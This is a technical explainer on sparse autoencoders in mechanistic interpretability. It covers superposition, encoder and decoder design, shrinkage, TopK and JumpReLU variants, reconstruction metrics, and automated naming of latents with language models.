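# Sparse autoencoders as translators of neural network hidden states into human concepts

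## Hidden states, concepts and what is claimed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. When a language model processes a word, its hidden state is a long list of numbers that a person can't interpret by looking at it. The SAE rewrites that list as a sum of a few components from a large set it has learned. Advocates say many of these components represent concepts people can name, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences and the Golden Gate Bridge. On this view, an SAE translates a network's hidden states into human concepts without being told the concepts in advance.

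The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal workings. Researchers adapted it to language models in 2022 and 2023 from older work on images and word meanings. They still disagree about how far to trust the translation.

### Hidden states and neurons

Take the sentence "The ferry crossed the river before dawn." A language model cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to each list: its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information already there. For one token, the list after layer ℓ is

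h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h_0 is the starting list. This running total is the token's hidden state, or activation vector, at that layer. It has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, one of the small language models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and 1,024 in the larger Pythia-410M. Researchers also apply SAEs to the numbers inside a single part of a layer, such as the MLP.

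After the model processes "river", the hidden state might reflect that the word names a body of water, that a boat was mentioned earlier, and that the sentence describes a past event. Each of these is a concept, a property of the input that a person can recognise. It is unclear where among the hidden state's 512 numbers each concept is represented.

A neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs a single number. Some neurons in image networks respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but this seems to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The main obstacle to matching each concept with one number is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues,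 2023) describes a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When the second neuron is active, a reader cannot tell from its value which of the four is present. A monosemantic neuron would respond to only one of them.

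### Directions instead of neurons

If single numbers are the wrong unit, combinations of them may be the right one. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of hidden states. "Feature" here means a property that the network itself represents, whether or not people have a word for it. A hidden state is then approximately a weighted sum of directions. With invented weights, the state at "river" could be

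h ≈ 3.0 × [body of water] + 1.5 × [boat journey] + 0.8 × [past narration],

where each bracket is a list of 512 numbers and each weight gives the strength of the feature. The three directions can run at any angle to the neurons, so a look at one neuron may reveal none of them.

The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers that stays the same in every context. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". This pattern is less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on the original tests but under 30% on a larger benchmark.

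Lee and colleagues also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. They therefore want every such claim to specify a model, layer, feature and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

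Lee and colleagues' survey describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read the board from the network's hidden states with a linear classifier. The classifier was only 62–75% accurate when it labelled stones as black or white, but 99% accurate when it labelled them as "my" stones or "your" stones. The hidden states did encode the board as directions, but using a concept that the researchers had not thought of first.

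### How many features fit

A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably has to represent far more than 512 properties of text. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular.

Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a tiny network trained to pass five features through a bottleneck of two numbers. They varied how often each feature was present. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

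The scheme works only if features rarely occur together. Suppose the directions of five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and each feature is measured by projecting the state onto its direction. If one feature is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. A threshold slightly above 0.31 removes every false reading. If two features with directions 144 degrees apart are both present at strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62.

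The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces can store many more features with little interference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that exponentially many features still fit when a linear operation must also be able to read each one out. These results show that a language model has room for superposition, but they leave open whether trained models use it.

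Polysemantic neurons do not settle whether superposition occurs either, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for either A or B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes two features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), accordingly classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact. Some researchers disputed it outright in 2026.

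Doubt about superposition is less of a problem for SAEs because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the same methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. The dependence on linearity is harder to avoid. An SAE can only add directions together, so it needs several of them to represent weekdays arranged in a circle.

### From images to language models

The technique is older than the hypotheses that now motivate it. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field broke natural images down into sums of a few learned parts, and found that the parts matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. This technique is called sparse coding or dictionary learning, where the dictionary is the full set of learned parts.

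Researchers then applied it to word vectors. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) collect the results in *From superposition to sparse codes*. Several of these results rest on a word intrusion test, in which people see some words that score high on one dimension, plus an outsider, and try to spot the outsider. A 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues raised precision on such a test from 46% with ordinary vectors to 92% with sparse ones. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), which started from a different set of vectors, reported a smaller gain, from 57% accuracy before the transformation to 71% after.

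In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) explained why the method should work. Under a simplified model of how text arises, they proved that the vector for a word with several senses, such as "tie" (a garment, a drawn match or the act of fastening), is close to a weighted sum of the vectors those senses would have if each were a separate word. Each sense is weighted by roughly its share of the word's uses. A vector can be split into a sum of others in infinitely many ways, so they split the vectors for the whole vocabulary at once, using only about 2,000 shared parts. A part that helps to build "tie" must then also help to build words like "shoe" and "jacket", which narrows down what it can be.

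Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) extended dictionary learning to transformers, the architecture of today's language models, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. Their dictionary covered the hidden states of all 12 layers of BERT, an early transformer. One of its directions responded to the word "left" in any sense at the bottom layer, but by layer 4 only to "left" meaning "departed". A simple classifier given only the strength of this direction identified whether "left" was a verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as the 96.3% achieved by a version of BERT trained specifically for such tagging.

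Classic dictionary learning solves a separate optimisation problem for every hidden state, which is too slow for large models. An SAE instead learns an encoder that computes the weights in one pass. Researchers had tried one on word vectors by 2017, but the work on language models began after *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Later that year, the AI safety company Conjecture released an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. A simple SAE recovered the directions that had generated artificial data, but the results on a small language model looked different, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to the Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues applied them to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Both groups reported directions that were easier to interpret than neurons.

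### Four separate claims

An SAE's code consists of units called latents. When a latent fires, it adds its own direction to the reconstruction, in proportion to how strongly it fires. To say that latents translate hidden states into concepts is to make four claims, here applied to the state at "river":

1. Reconstruction: a few latents, out of thousands, add up to nearly the original 512 numbers.
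2. Coherence: the inputs that fire one of these latents have something in common that a person recognises, such as bodies of water.
3. Use: the model itself relies on that property, for example when it predicts the next word.
4. Non-arbitrariness: another training run would arrive at the same set of latents.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence of coherence, because training rewards only low error and few active latents. It could produce a latent that fires for both rivers and telephone numbers if that reduced the error. Bricken and colleagues hoped that a measure of how compactly an SAE describes the data would identify the best dictionary, but in general it did not track how interpretable the latents seemed to them. In Conjecture's experiments with artificial data, an SAE could reconstruct the data well and still miss the directions underlying it when the pressure towards sparsity was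 too weak.

An SAE's latents can be coherent because of patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. Any sufficiently detailed record of a sentence about rivers contains the information that it is about rivers, and an SAE can pick up that regularity even if no later layer uses it. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility about their own latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) shows that this is a practical concern, because latents from untrained transformers had interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. Lee and colleagues distinguish more generally between forming a representation and using it. A classifier that reads a property from the hidden state can only establish that the model formed the representation. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the hidden state and observing the output.

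Even if strengthening the "body of water" latent changes the model's predictions, another SAE might instead have separate latents for rivers and lakes, and strengthening those could work just as well. Barez and colleagues likewise point out that a direction that makes a model refuse requests need not be the only way, or the whole way, the model represents refusing. Conjecture assumed that a dictionary has "only one way to be right", so it proposed agreement between separately trained dictionaries as a sign of success. Theorems and repeated training are the ways to test that assumption. Either way, agreement between two SAEs would not show that the model uses what they found, because both can find the same regularity in the same text.

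### What "without supervision" covers

The usual way to look for a concept in hidden states is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on labelled examples. To look for the concept of a river, for instance, someone has to collect sentences with and without rivers and label them. A probe can therefore confirm only structure that its makers already had in mind, which is one reason Yun and colleagues preferred dictionary learning. An SAE is instead trained to reproduce the hidden states it receives. Its training uses no concept labels, and Cunningham and colleagues call the method "unsupervised" in this sense.

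People still make many decisions. They choose the layer and the text. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion hidden states from a standard collection of documents, and a concept that hardly occurs in those documents has little chance of getting a latent. They also choose the number of latents, which in the same study ran from 512 to 131,072 for the same 512 neurons. Finally, they set the strength of the sparsity penalty, which determines how many latents may be used to reconstruct each hidden state. Conjecture found that dictionaries with more latents need stronger penalties, so the two settings have to be tuned together. With a real language model, there is also no known set of correct latents to tune against.

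Human judgement fills part of that gap. Bricken and colleagues list manual inspection first among the guides for their training decisions, and they used it to check whether the features seemed interpretable. This is a reasonable check, but it means that people's sense of what makes a concept had some influence on which SAEs were kept, even though none was trained on labels. It also makes the coherence of the final latents a little less surprising than if nobody had inspected any features until the end.

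A trained SAE yields numbered latents. A person or another language model then examines the passages that activate each latent and writes a description. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-4, which described one latent as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'". A language model used this way learned its vocabulary from human writing, and it will produce an English phrase for a latent whether or not English has a good one. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may represent and reuse concepts that have no natural human description. The SAE could find the right direction for such a concept and the translation would still be wrong.

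## How a sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into parts

Researchers train each SAE on hidden states from one layer of one language model. They run a large amount of text through the model and store that layer's hidden state for every token. The SAE never receives the text itself, and training it does not change the language model.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE on hidden states from OpenAI's GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens. They chose a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, where they expected many features not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They fed in the text in stretches of 64 tokens, and later suggested that this was too short to bring out the most interesting behaviour. A latent can't learn to track a pattern that only appears over several pages if no training example is that long.

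Researchers usually rescale the hidden states before training. Gao and colleagues centred each one and scaled it to length 1. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) divided all the states from a layer by a single number, because raw sizes can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. These choices affect which errors count as large.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Take a hidden state x of 512 numbers and an SAE with 8,192 latents. The encoder computes

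z = f(Wx + b).

W has one row of 512 numbers for each latent. The autoencoder multiplies each row by x, number by number, and adds up the products to get one reading per latent. Adding b then shifts each reading up or down. In the original design, f is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result z is a list of 8,192 strengths, nearly all of them zero. Latents with nonzero strengths are called active, and the average number of active latents per hidden state is called L0.

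The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₈₁₉₂d₈₁₉₂.

Here c is a constant list of 512 numbers (the decoder's bias), and dᵢ is the direction of latent i. Inactive latents contribute nothing, so the sum has one term for each active latent. Each latent has an encoder row, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues make the two identical at the start of training, but the two can diverge as training continues.

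Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z₈₁₉₂),

averaged over many hidden states. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that without a penalty the SAE could reproduce its inputs without separating anything. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

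Most training methods also fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could double every direction and halve every strength, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged while halving the penalty.

Once training ends, the encoder's output for "river" might be a list of 40 latent numbers, each with a strength.

### A worked example

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, c is zero, and the SAE has three latents with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). There are two simple ways to write the state (1.2, 1.6):

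- 1.2 × d₁ + 1.6 × d₂, with a total strength of 2.8
- 2.0 × d₃, with a total strength of 2.0

Both are exact, so the squared error can't distinguish them from each other or from the mixtures in between. For any number a from 0 to 2, the sum of a × d₃, (1.2 − 0.6a) × d₁ and (1.6 − 0.8a) × d₂ is exactly (1.2, 1.6), and its total strength is 2.8 − 0.4a. The penalty is lowest at a = 2, where d₃ alone is active, because d₃ points straight at the state, while d₁ and d₂ reach it along two sides of a rectangle.

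This is the right answer if the network has a feature in the direction d₃, but the wrong one if the state contains two independent features, along d₁ and d₂, that happen to be present in these proportions. The loss is the same in both cases. The SAE has too few latents to learn a direction for every such coincidence, so a direction like d₃ is worth including only if many hidden states lie near it.

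The encoder has to compute each latent's reading in one step, so it helps for a latent's encoder row to differ from its decoder direction. If latent 1's encoder row were the same as its decoder direction, (1, 0), its reading for the state (1.2, 1.6) would be 1.2, and it would fire when it shouldn't. With the row (1, −0.75), the reading is 1.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 0, while the state (1, 0) still gives a reading of 1.

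### Shrinkage

The penalty also has an unwanted effect on the winning latent. Let λ be 0.4 and let z be the strength of latent 3. The state lies at distance 2 along d₃, so the loss is

(2 − z)² + 0.4z.

The loss is lowest at z = 1.8, where its derivative, 2z − 3.6, is zero. The loss there is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the correct strength of 2, where all of it comes from the penalty. Training therefore settles on 1.8 and reconstructs the state as (1.08, 1.44), which is 10% too short. When only one latent is active, the penalty reduces its strength by a fixed λ/2, here 0.2. A feature of strength 0.4 would lose half its strength, and one of strength 0.2 or less would be reduced to zero.

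Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage in real SAEs by keeping the same latents active and recomputing their strengths to minimize the error. In ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on strength, the recomputed strengths tended to be higher than the encoder's. Using them improved the reconstruction, but closed only part of the gap to the team's SAEs trained without such a penalty.

In the Gated SAE, an early remedy for shrinkage, one part of the encoder selects which latents fire and another estimates their strengths, and the penalty applies only to the first part. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that these SAEs often needed about half as many active latents for the same quality of reconstruction. Most of the gain came from better directions, and only a small part from removing shrinkage. In a blinded comparison, human raters found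 the latents about as interpretable as before.

### Other ways to limit the active latents

Shrinkage happens because the penalty depends on how strongly latents activate, although its purpose is to limit how many are active. Later designs limit that number more directly.

In the **TopK** autoencoder, Gao and colleagues removed the penalty and kept only the k largest readings for each hidden state, setting the rest to zero. If the encoder rows in the worked example equal the directions, the readings are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With k = 1, only latent 3 stays active, at its full strength of 2.0. Researchers no longer have to search for the λ that gives the L0 they want. In Gao and colleagues' tests, TopK also reconstructed hidden states better than ReLU at the same L0.

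The drawback is that a TopK SAE gives every token exactly k active latents, whether the token is a comma or the key word of a legal argument. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal". They also found that a TopK SAE overfits to its k, since reconstruction got worse when they allowed many more active latents after training.

A subtler problem with TopK is that, with k = 2, both ways of writing (1.2, 1.6) have zero loss, so nothing favours the simpler one. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found this ambiguity in real models whose hidden states vary mostly along one direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose sideways parts cancel. Using several latents requires a larger total strength, which the old penalty discourages but TopK does not. SAEs that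 differed only in their random starting values learned different combinations.

**BatchTopK** applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of hidden states instead of to each one. With 4,096 states in a batch and an average of 50 active latents per state, training keeps the 204,800 largest readings in the batch. A complicated token can then use 90 latents and a comma only 10. But whether a latent stays active in training also depends on which other texts are in the batch.

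**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold. A reading below the threshold becomes zero, and a reading above it passes through unchanged. Suppose latent 3's encoder row is (0.6, 0.8). Its reading is 2.0 for the state (1.2, 1.6), but it also reads 0.6 for (1, 0) and 0.8 for (0, 1), which latents 1 and 2 already represent. A threshold of 0.9 removes the two unwanted readings and keeps the 2.0. An ordinary ReLU could remove them only by subtracting at least 0.8 from every reading, which would reduce the 2.0 to 1.2 or less. A steeper encoder row could restore the 2.0, but then the reading for a state half as large would be too low.

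JumpReLU SAEs are harder to train. The loss penalizes the number of active latents, but a tiny change to a threshold usually leaves that number the same, so the ordinary gradient doesn't indicate which way to move the threshold. Training must use an approximate gradient, which adds a setting to tune. McDougall and colleagues made the penalty grow with the square of the distance from a target L0, which lets them choose the L0 in advance, as with TopK. They also added a penalty for latents that fire very often. In its strong form, this penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

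The **Matryoshka** method, named after Russian nesting dolls, addresses a problem called absorption by changing what each part of the dictionary has to do. For example, an SAE might have one latent for words beginning with S and another for the word "snake". Both should fire on "snake", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent by building the S-direction into the "snake" latent. The general latent then fires on words beginning with S except "snake", and a person who reads its examples may never notice the exception.

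A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the hidden state several times, for instance with its first 1,000 latents, then its first 4,000, then all of them. The first reconstruction can't use a "snake" latent further down the list, so a general latent for words starting with S among the first 1,000 has to cover "snake" too. Shi and colleagues report that on Google's Gemma-2-2B this reduced a measure of absorption for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, though the SAE explained two percentage points less of the variance. The nesting also builds in the researchers' assumption that concepts form a hierarchy from general to specific. In networks trained on board games, where the right answers are known, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than the others.

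These designs can be combined. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 use JumpReLU with Matryoshka training.

All of them let the strengths take any positive value, and a strength can itself carry information. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a latent that fires strongly inside the documentation of Python programs and weakly in unrelated contexts. They tried to stop strengths from carrying information by allowing only the values 0 and 1. They worked mostly with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of a model's MLP from its input. The language model's predictions got worse when it ran with the binary versions. Some binary latents also fired on more than half of all tokens with no pattern that a person could recognise, whereas no ordinary latent fired on more than 10%. Quirke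 and colleagues suspect that the information in the weak activations had moved into these latents. If so, a list of active latents is an incomplete translation unless it includes their strengths.

Researchers have to choose the L0 whichever design they use. If it is too low or too high, latents can mix several concepts, an effect that is easiest to see in artificial data.

### Dead latents

A latent that never fires adds nothing to any reconstruction, so training to reduce the reconstruction error does not adjust it, and it tends to stay inactive. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. In their experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Anthropic's largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million were alive.

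Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead latents in two ways. They initialized each latent's encoder row to equal its decoder direction, so that from the start it responds to the pattern it helps rebuild. They also added a second, smaller loss that trains a selection of dead latents to reconstruct what the live latents miss, which gives the dead latents a gradient again. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

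*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses the same auxiliary loss with a weight of 1/32 and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs. Dead latents are now mostly a solved problem at these sizes. But a latent only has to fire sometimes to count as live, so having few dead latents is not evidence that the live ones mean anything.

### How large released SAEs are

In 2024, the GPT-4 SAE and its Anthropic counterpart showed that the method could be applied to the leading models of the time. Outside researchers could do little with either SAE because the models were closed. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training a comprehensive set of SAEs was limiting research outside industry. Google DeepMind therefore released more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and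 some layers of the 27-billion version.

Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and a few layers also have SAEs with up to a million. The target L0 ranges from 10 to 150.

Qwen-Scope covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Its SAEs have 32,000 to 128,000 latents, which is 16 to 64 times the length of the hidden states, and k is 50 or 100. The text used to train the SAEs is private. Six of the seven models are base models, which have not been further trained into chat assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a suite of SAEs, trained on public text, for the chat versions of Qwen3.

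The number of latents does not measure how many concepts a model has. Shi and colleagues note that, according to the first Gemma Scope release, many of its latents probably overlap, and 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. More latents are still useful for reducing reconstruction error, which Gao and colleagues found falls along a smooth curve as the number of latents grows. They also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error.

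### Explained variance

The commonest measure of a reconstruction is explained variance:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean).

The fraction of variance explained measures how closely an SAE's output matches the original hidden states. An SAE that always outputs the average hidden state scores 0, and one that reproduces every hidden state exactly scores 1. Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet scored at least 0.65.

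An SAE can easily reach a high explained variance in uninteresting ways. If k is close to the number of dimensions, almost any set of directions can reconstruct the hidden state well. Gao and colleagues observe that an SAE with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible hidden state. It would reconstruct each state perfectly with a single active latent but reveal no structure. Explained variance is therefore meaningful only alongside the L0 and the number of latents.

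The share of variance that an SAE explains can be misleading. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. About 99.9% of the variance at this model's middle layer lies along one direction because of massive activations, a few enormous values that occur at particular tokens and draw the model's attention to them. The SAEs reconstructed this direction almost perfectly, but they missed 33% of the remaining 0.11% of the variance, which contains nearly everything that distinguishes one ordinary text from another. This lowered the overall score by only about 0.04 percentage points.

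Delisle and Tan then checked released SAEs. In the first Gemma Scope, Llama Scope (a suite for Llama 3.1) and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the unexplained share was typically only 2–5% larger once they excluded the dominant direction. In Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice as large. For Qwen-Scope it was about 99 times as large on unfiltered text, but the Qwen Team had removed hidden states of extreme size before training, and when Delisle and Tan did the same before testing, the difference almost vanished. The problem comes mainly from how people prepare the data and report the score. Delisle and Tan propose subtracting the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards, which reduced the error on the rest of the hidden state by up to 34%.

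### Running the model on reconstructions

A more demanding test is to run the language model on the reconstruction. Researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace each hidden state with the SAE's version, and then run the remaining layers. They measure how much worse the model predicts the next token, usually by comparing its loss with and without the replacement. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

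Replacing a hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring the rise in the model's loss can reveal errors that explained variance misses, since even a small error can raise the loss a lot if it affects something the model relies on. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the full hidden state raised the loss more than SAEs on the output of a single MLP or attention layer, although the unexplained variance was roughly the same. That is unsurprising, because the full hidden state carries everything that the later layers receive, while the output of a single MLP or attention layer is only an addition to it.

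A rise in loss is hard to judge in isolation, so many papers convert it into "loss recovered":

1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with the layer zeroed − original loss).

Zeroing the layer replaces the entire hidden state with zeros. This removes the information the later layers use, so the model's predictions become close to useless. The denominator is then so large that almost any reconstruction scores well.

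In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), a JumpReLU SAE with 4,096 latents, 38 of them active on average, raised Gemma-2-2B's loss by 0.365, for a loss-recovered score of 95.1%. Together, these figures imply that zeroing the layer raises the loss by about 7.4. Despite the 95.1% score, the rise of 0.365 means that the model's typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean) fell by about 31%. With 155 active latents, the loss rose by 0.116 and the score was 98.4%.

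Some researchers replace the hidden state with its average instead of zeros, which gives a less extreme baseline. Shi and colleagues warn that scores computed with different baselines are not comparable.

Gao and colleagues proposed a different measure, the computing power needed to train a language model as good as the one running on reconstructions. Their GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the layer. But by the proposed measure, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

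Both numbers describe the same increase in loss. They differ so much because a language model's loss falls very slowly as the computing power used to train it increases. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, a version trained with a tenth of the computing power has a loss of 2.2, and zeroing a layer of the full model raises its loss to 12. An SAE that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2 avoids 1 − 0.2/10 = 98% of the increase caused by zeroing the layer, but leaves the model with the same loss as the version trained with a tenth of the computing power. That 0.2 difference reflects most of what a model learns late in training, including much of what makes it useful.

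The conversion to computing power is the more informative of the two measures, but it is harder to make because it requires the losses of smaller models from the same family, which OpenAI had and outsiders often lack. The 10% figure doesn't mean that the SAE found 10% of GPT-4's concepts. A model can lose a lot of performance from small errors in every concept or from missing a few important ones entirely, and it's impossible to tell which from the loss alone.

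### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers call the difference x − x̂ the SAE's dark matter. Some of it comes from known faults such as shrinkage and dead latents, and some consists of features that the SAE has no latent for, since wide SAEs capture features that narrow ones miss. Rare features are the most likely to be missing. In tests with artificial data, SAEs recovered frequent features better than infrequent ones.

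Adding latents may not remove the rest. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 SAEs, and it fitted much better when it included a part that never goes away. With 32 active latents, this part comes to about 20% of the variance, however many latents there are. Shi and colleagues cite a similar fit by Engels and colleagues for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where the unexplained share is

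0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

for an SAE with n latents. That works out at 31% for 16,000 latents, 22% for a million, and never less than 18.6%. Both floors are extrapolations beyond the sizes that anyone trained, but it is striking that they are so close for different models and different types of SAE.

There are several possible explanations for the error floor. Gao and colleagues suggest that hidden states may contain unstructured noise, which no small set of directions can describe. Engels and colleagues propose a dense component, spread over too many dimensions for a sparse sum to describe well. They also found that a linear function of the hidden state can predict much of the error, so the error has considerable structure and can't be only an accident of training. Curved representations could also contribute. One language model represents the number of characters in a line of text as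 a position along a curve, which poses the same difficulty for an SAE as the circle of weekdays.

Variance is a poor guide to how much a part of the hidden state influences the model's behaviour, so the part an SAE misses may still matter. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that had 593 latents near one high-variance direction, even though altering that direction anywhere after the first token barely changed the model's output. An end-to-end SAE, which learns to preserve the model's predictions as well as its later hidden states, had two latents for the same direction. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs in a similar way. Such training can reduce the damage to the model's predictions by more than half at the same L0, but different runs produce different latents when preserving the predictions is the only goal.

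More worryingly, an SAE could explain more than 90% of the variance in hidden states and still miss all of the part that most directly affects which words the model goes on to produce. A 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues, summarised by Shi and colleagues, found that this part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance for a typical concept. When the researchers swapped it for the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped everything else instead. The experiment did not test whether SAEs miss this part.

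McDougall and colleagues list as open problems how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice. For now, if an SAE has no latent for a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent from the hidden state.

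## Naming the parts and rating how well the names fit

The latents of a trained SAE are numbered but not named. Because there can be millions of them, researchers usually have language models write and test descriptions of what each one represents. These tests help assess the claim that latents make sense to people.

### From firing texts to a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline for this and released software that runs it. It has four steps:

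1. Run the language model and its SAE over a large body of text, here 10 million tokens from the web, and record where each latent fires.
2. For each latent, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires. Mark the tokens it fires on and list the strengths.
3. Give the passages to a language model, the explainer, with instructions to state concisely what they have in common.
4. Give the description and some new passages to a language model, the scorer, and measure how well it can tell where the latent fires.

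The first step misses some latents. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% never fired on the 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. The second step hides any pattern that spans more than 32 tokens.

The choice of passages also affects the explainer's description. For one latent, the strongest passages were about buffers, and the explainer described something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given passages sampled at random across all strengths, it also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. The scorer classified 93% of new passages correctly with this wider description, compared with 74% for the narrower one. For another latent, the strongest passages were about food and leftovers, and the resulting description scored 89%. Random sampling mixed in so many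 weak and varied cases that the explainer produced only a vague remark about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%, barely better than guessing.

In a test on more than 500 latents, descriptions written from passages sampled across all activation strengths were better on average than those written from only the strongest passages. Descriptions from the strongest passages were better at ruling out passages that don't activate the latent, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Testing them only on the strongest passages would not reveal these misses.

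The choice of explainer matters less, as long as the model is capable. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person scored about the same. Much smaller models do worse. In *FADE*, which presents a framework for testing descriptions, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters often failed even to follow the required format.

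Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing descriptions for a million latents at $200. Scoring 100,000 of them with one of the cheaper tests costs about $590, roughly thirty times as much per latent, so cost has strongly influenced which scores researchers use.

### Scoring a description

The oldest score, simulation, comes from research on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 and then predict, from each description alone, how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. OpenAI published descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, but called the descriptions imperfect.

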